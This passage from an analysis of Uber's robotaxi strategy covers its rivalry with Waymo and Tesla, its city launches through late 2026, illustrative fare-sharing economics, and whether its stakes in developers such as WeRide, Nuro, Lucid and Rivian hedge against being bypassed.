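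金融界's *Waymo拟终止与优步Robotaxi合作，2028年将独立进军奥斯汀亚特兰大* (2026), a machine-written Chinese digest of press reports, lists other complaints the companies have about each other. Waymo was unhappy about how clean its cars were and how Uber planned their routes. Uber complained that the cars could suddenly become unavailable in bad weather and that the deal's financial terms were unsustainable. The digest may have some details wrong, but if the complaint about the terms is accurate, Waymo got the better deal even though Uber has far more riders.

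The digest also reports that Uber and Waymo have lobbied against each other's interests. In New Jersey, Uber proposed a three-year trial in which human drivers would make at least 85% of trips. If such a rule applied to each app, Uber could meet it easily, but Waymo, which has no drivers, could operate only by joining an app that had them. Waymo supported high licence fees for new robotaxi operators. Each company seems to have sought regulation that suits it, much as Lemley and Wansley warned, and Uber could do so without owning shares in any other company.

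Tesla needs Uber even less, because it makes the cars, writes the software and has run its own robotaxi app since opening a service in Austin in June 2025. It also competes in Germany, where dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Robotaxis* (2026) describes a race between Munich and Berlin to introduce self-driving taxis.

Several of Uber's partners also work with Lyft. Baidu has agreements with both companies in Europe, May Mobility supplies Lyft in Atlanta, and Waymo chose Lyft as its partner in Nashville. Motional carried Lyft passengers in Las Vegas for years before its cars returned to Uber. Grab, another ride-hailing company, has invested in WeRide. Uber's contracts with Rivian, Lucid and Waabi, however, initially reserve their robotaxis for Uber or restrict sales to its competitors.

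### Robotaxis on Uber's app by December 2026

In November 2025 Uber expected to have autonomous vehicles in at least ten cities by the end of 2026, according to TheFly. The table shows where the main projects stand.

| City | Developer | Uber's tie | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | WeRide | Stake | Rides since December 2024, with no human in some cars since November 2025 |
| Riyadh | WeRide | Stake | Rides since 2025 |
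| Dubai | WeRide | Stake | Rides since December 2025 |
| Dallas | Avride | Stake | Rides since December 2025, at first with a safety driver |
| Austin | Waymo | Contract | Driverless since March 2025 |
| Atlanta | Waymo | Contract | Driverless since June 2025 |
| Las Vegas | Motional | Contract | Driverless since December 2026 |
| Munich | Momenta | Contract | Test rides with customers since November 2026 |
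| San Francisco Bay Area | Nuro and Lucid | Stakes | Driverless tests, no public rides yet |
| Phoenix | Waymo | Contract | Ended in 2026 |

Seven of these services are open to the public, or eight counting Munich's test rides. Uber may reach ten with smaller or supervised launches elsewhere. Uber owns no shares in the companies that supply the driverless cars in Austin, Atlanta and Las Vegas. Broderick (2026), in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, reported the latest of these launches on 2 December.

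Uber's investments in Nuro and Lucid have produced working cars, but the public launch has slipped from late 2026 to the first quarter of 2027, a modest delay for this industry. *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026) reports that the partners began driverless tests in November 2026 in the Bay Area cities of Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Nuro had tested the cars with safety operators since December 2025, and that California gave it a permit for driverless tests in May. Uber's employees will be the first passengers.

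When it published its third-quarter results, Uber announced plans for more than 2,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). That is less than 2% of the 120,000 in the August plan. If each car made 20 trips a day, 2,000 cars would provide 40,000 of the roughly 45 million trips and deliveries that Uber handles daily, or about 0.1%, and 120,000 cars would provide about 5%.

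Measurements of each app's share of trips are scarce and mostly old. In November 2024 the data firm YipitData put Waymo at 22% of rides in its San Francisco service area, level with Lyft. Uber had 55%, down from 66% in August 2023, before Waymo opened its service there to the general public. Uber may not have lost rides, since it would have kept the same number if the market had grown by 20%. Waymo probably enlarged the market, but shares alone do not show by how much.

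YipitData also estimated that Waymo's cars provided about a fifth of Uber's rides in Austin in the last week of March 2025, within weeks of the launch. Uber had about 100 Waymo cars there that spring. If each made 25 trips a day, they would have made 2,500 in total, so Uber would have provided only 12,500 rides a day in a city of about a million people. The estimate therefore probably covers only the part of Austin where the robotaxis ran.

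Tessier (2026) reports in *Uber : les robotaxis en renfort face au ralentissement* that Uber's ride-hailing business slowed in the third quarter of 2026 while delivery lifted the results. Szumski (2026) also finds in *Uber Earnings*, a Morningstar analyst's note, that delivery eased some but not all worries about ride-hailing. It is uncertain whether robotaxis caused the slowdown. Researchers would have to compare Uber's growth in cities with and without Waymo or Tesla to find out, but Uber does not publish growth by city.

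### Who keeps the fare

Uber has not published its share of driverless fares. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has described three kinds of arrangement. Uber may split each fare with the developer, pay the developer a fixed rate whatever the rider pays, or license the software for cars that Uber or a fleet partner owns. These arrangements expose Uber to very different risks. For illustration, Uber might keep 20% of each fare under the first, pay the developer $17 a trip under the second, and spend $15 a trip under the third, including $4 for the software.

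| Arrangement | Uber's gain on a $20 fare | Uber's gain on a $14 fare |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fare | $4.00 | $2.80 |
| Fixed rate | $3.00 | −$3.00 |
| Licensed software, Uber owns the car | $5.00 | −$1.00 |

Licensing self-driving software is the most profitable arrangement for Uber when fares are high and cars are busy, but it also exposes Uber to the risk of owning cars, which it has mostly left to its drivers until now. Under the Rivian contract, for example, Uber or its fleet partners buy the cars and Uber pays for the software. Uber could keep much of the fare if several developers offer about equally good systems, because they will have to compete on licence fees. If only one system is good enough, its owner can raise the fee until Uber earns very little.

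Uber's app complements self-driving software, so Uber would do best if many adequate systems existed and none was much better than the rest. This gives Uber a reason to fund many developers and to share driving data among them. Its stakes therefore look sensible even if most of the companies never earn a profit.

### A hedge that may fail when Uber needs it

Uber's shareholdings have not reliably held their value. In the third quarter of 2026, Uber recorded a pre-tax loss of $476 million on its equity stakes, about a third of its operating income of $1.4 billion. The figure covers all of its stakes, which have included Didi, Grab and Aurora as well as the newer robotaxi companies, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the loss came from the robotaxi investments. It is also a paper loss, which a rise in share prices could reverse. In November 2025 Uber told investors that it planned to "opportunistically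 monetize" its stakes over time, according to TheFly. That plan makes more sense if Uber's access to cars comes from its contracts rather than its shareholdings.

Uber's investments have so far secured more rights than vehicles in service. Uber has a claim on tens of thousands of future cars and a ten-year agreement with Rivian. WeRide's robotaxis already operate through Uber in the Gulf, and Avride's have begun to do so in Dallas. Waymo and Motional made similar arrangements with Uber without selling it any shares, which suggests that access to its riders was enough to attract them. Rivian, by contrast, had no robotaxi system and might not have started on one so soon without Uber's money and orders.

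The argument that Uber's contracts foreclose competition is weak at present. The contracts keep some suppliers away from Lyft, but Rivian has no Level 4 cars to withhold yet, and Lyft can turn to Waymo, Baidu and May Mobility. The contracts would become a serious problem for competition if only two or three systems proved safe and cheap enough, and Uber had exclusive rights to one while the owners of the others ran their own apps. Regulators would then want to know how long Rivian's exclusivity lasts and how large Uber's head start is in each city.

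Uber's investments are best explained as insurance against being bypassed. The company has spread its money across competing technologies, attached supply rights to its largest stakes, and kept most of the payments conditional. It can afford this, since the shares total $2.5 billion, less than its adjusted EBITDA of $3.0 billion for a single quarter.

Uber's stakes are an odd form of insurance, however. Uber would be hurt most if Waymo or Tesla won riders over to their own apps, and the developers that depend on Uber for riders would probably lose value too. Shares in Alphabet or Tesla would protect Uber better against that outcome, though they would not supply it with cars. Uber's stakes pay off if one of its partners builds a system close to Waymo's in quality, but the supply contract would then matter far more than the shares.

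A firmer judgement would need figures that the companies keep private. The most useful would be the number of driverless trips on Uber by developer and city, and Uber's share of each fare, which would show whether Uber favours the companies it partly owns and whether it earns anything from robotaxis. The length of the exclusivity periods and the size of the minimum orders would show what Rivian, Lucid and Waabi received for turning away Uber's competitors. Uber would also have to report its gains and losses on shares separately for each company before anyone could work out what these investments have cost it.
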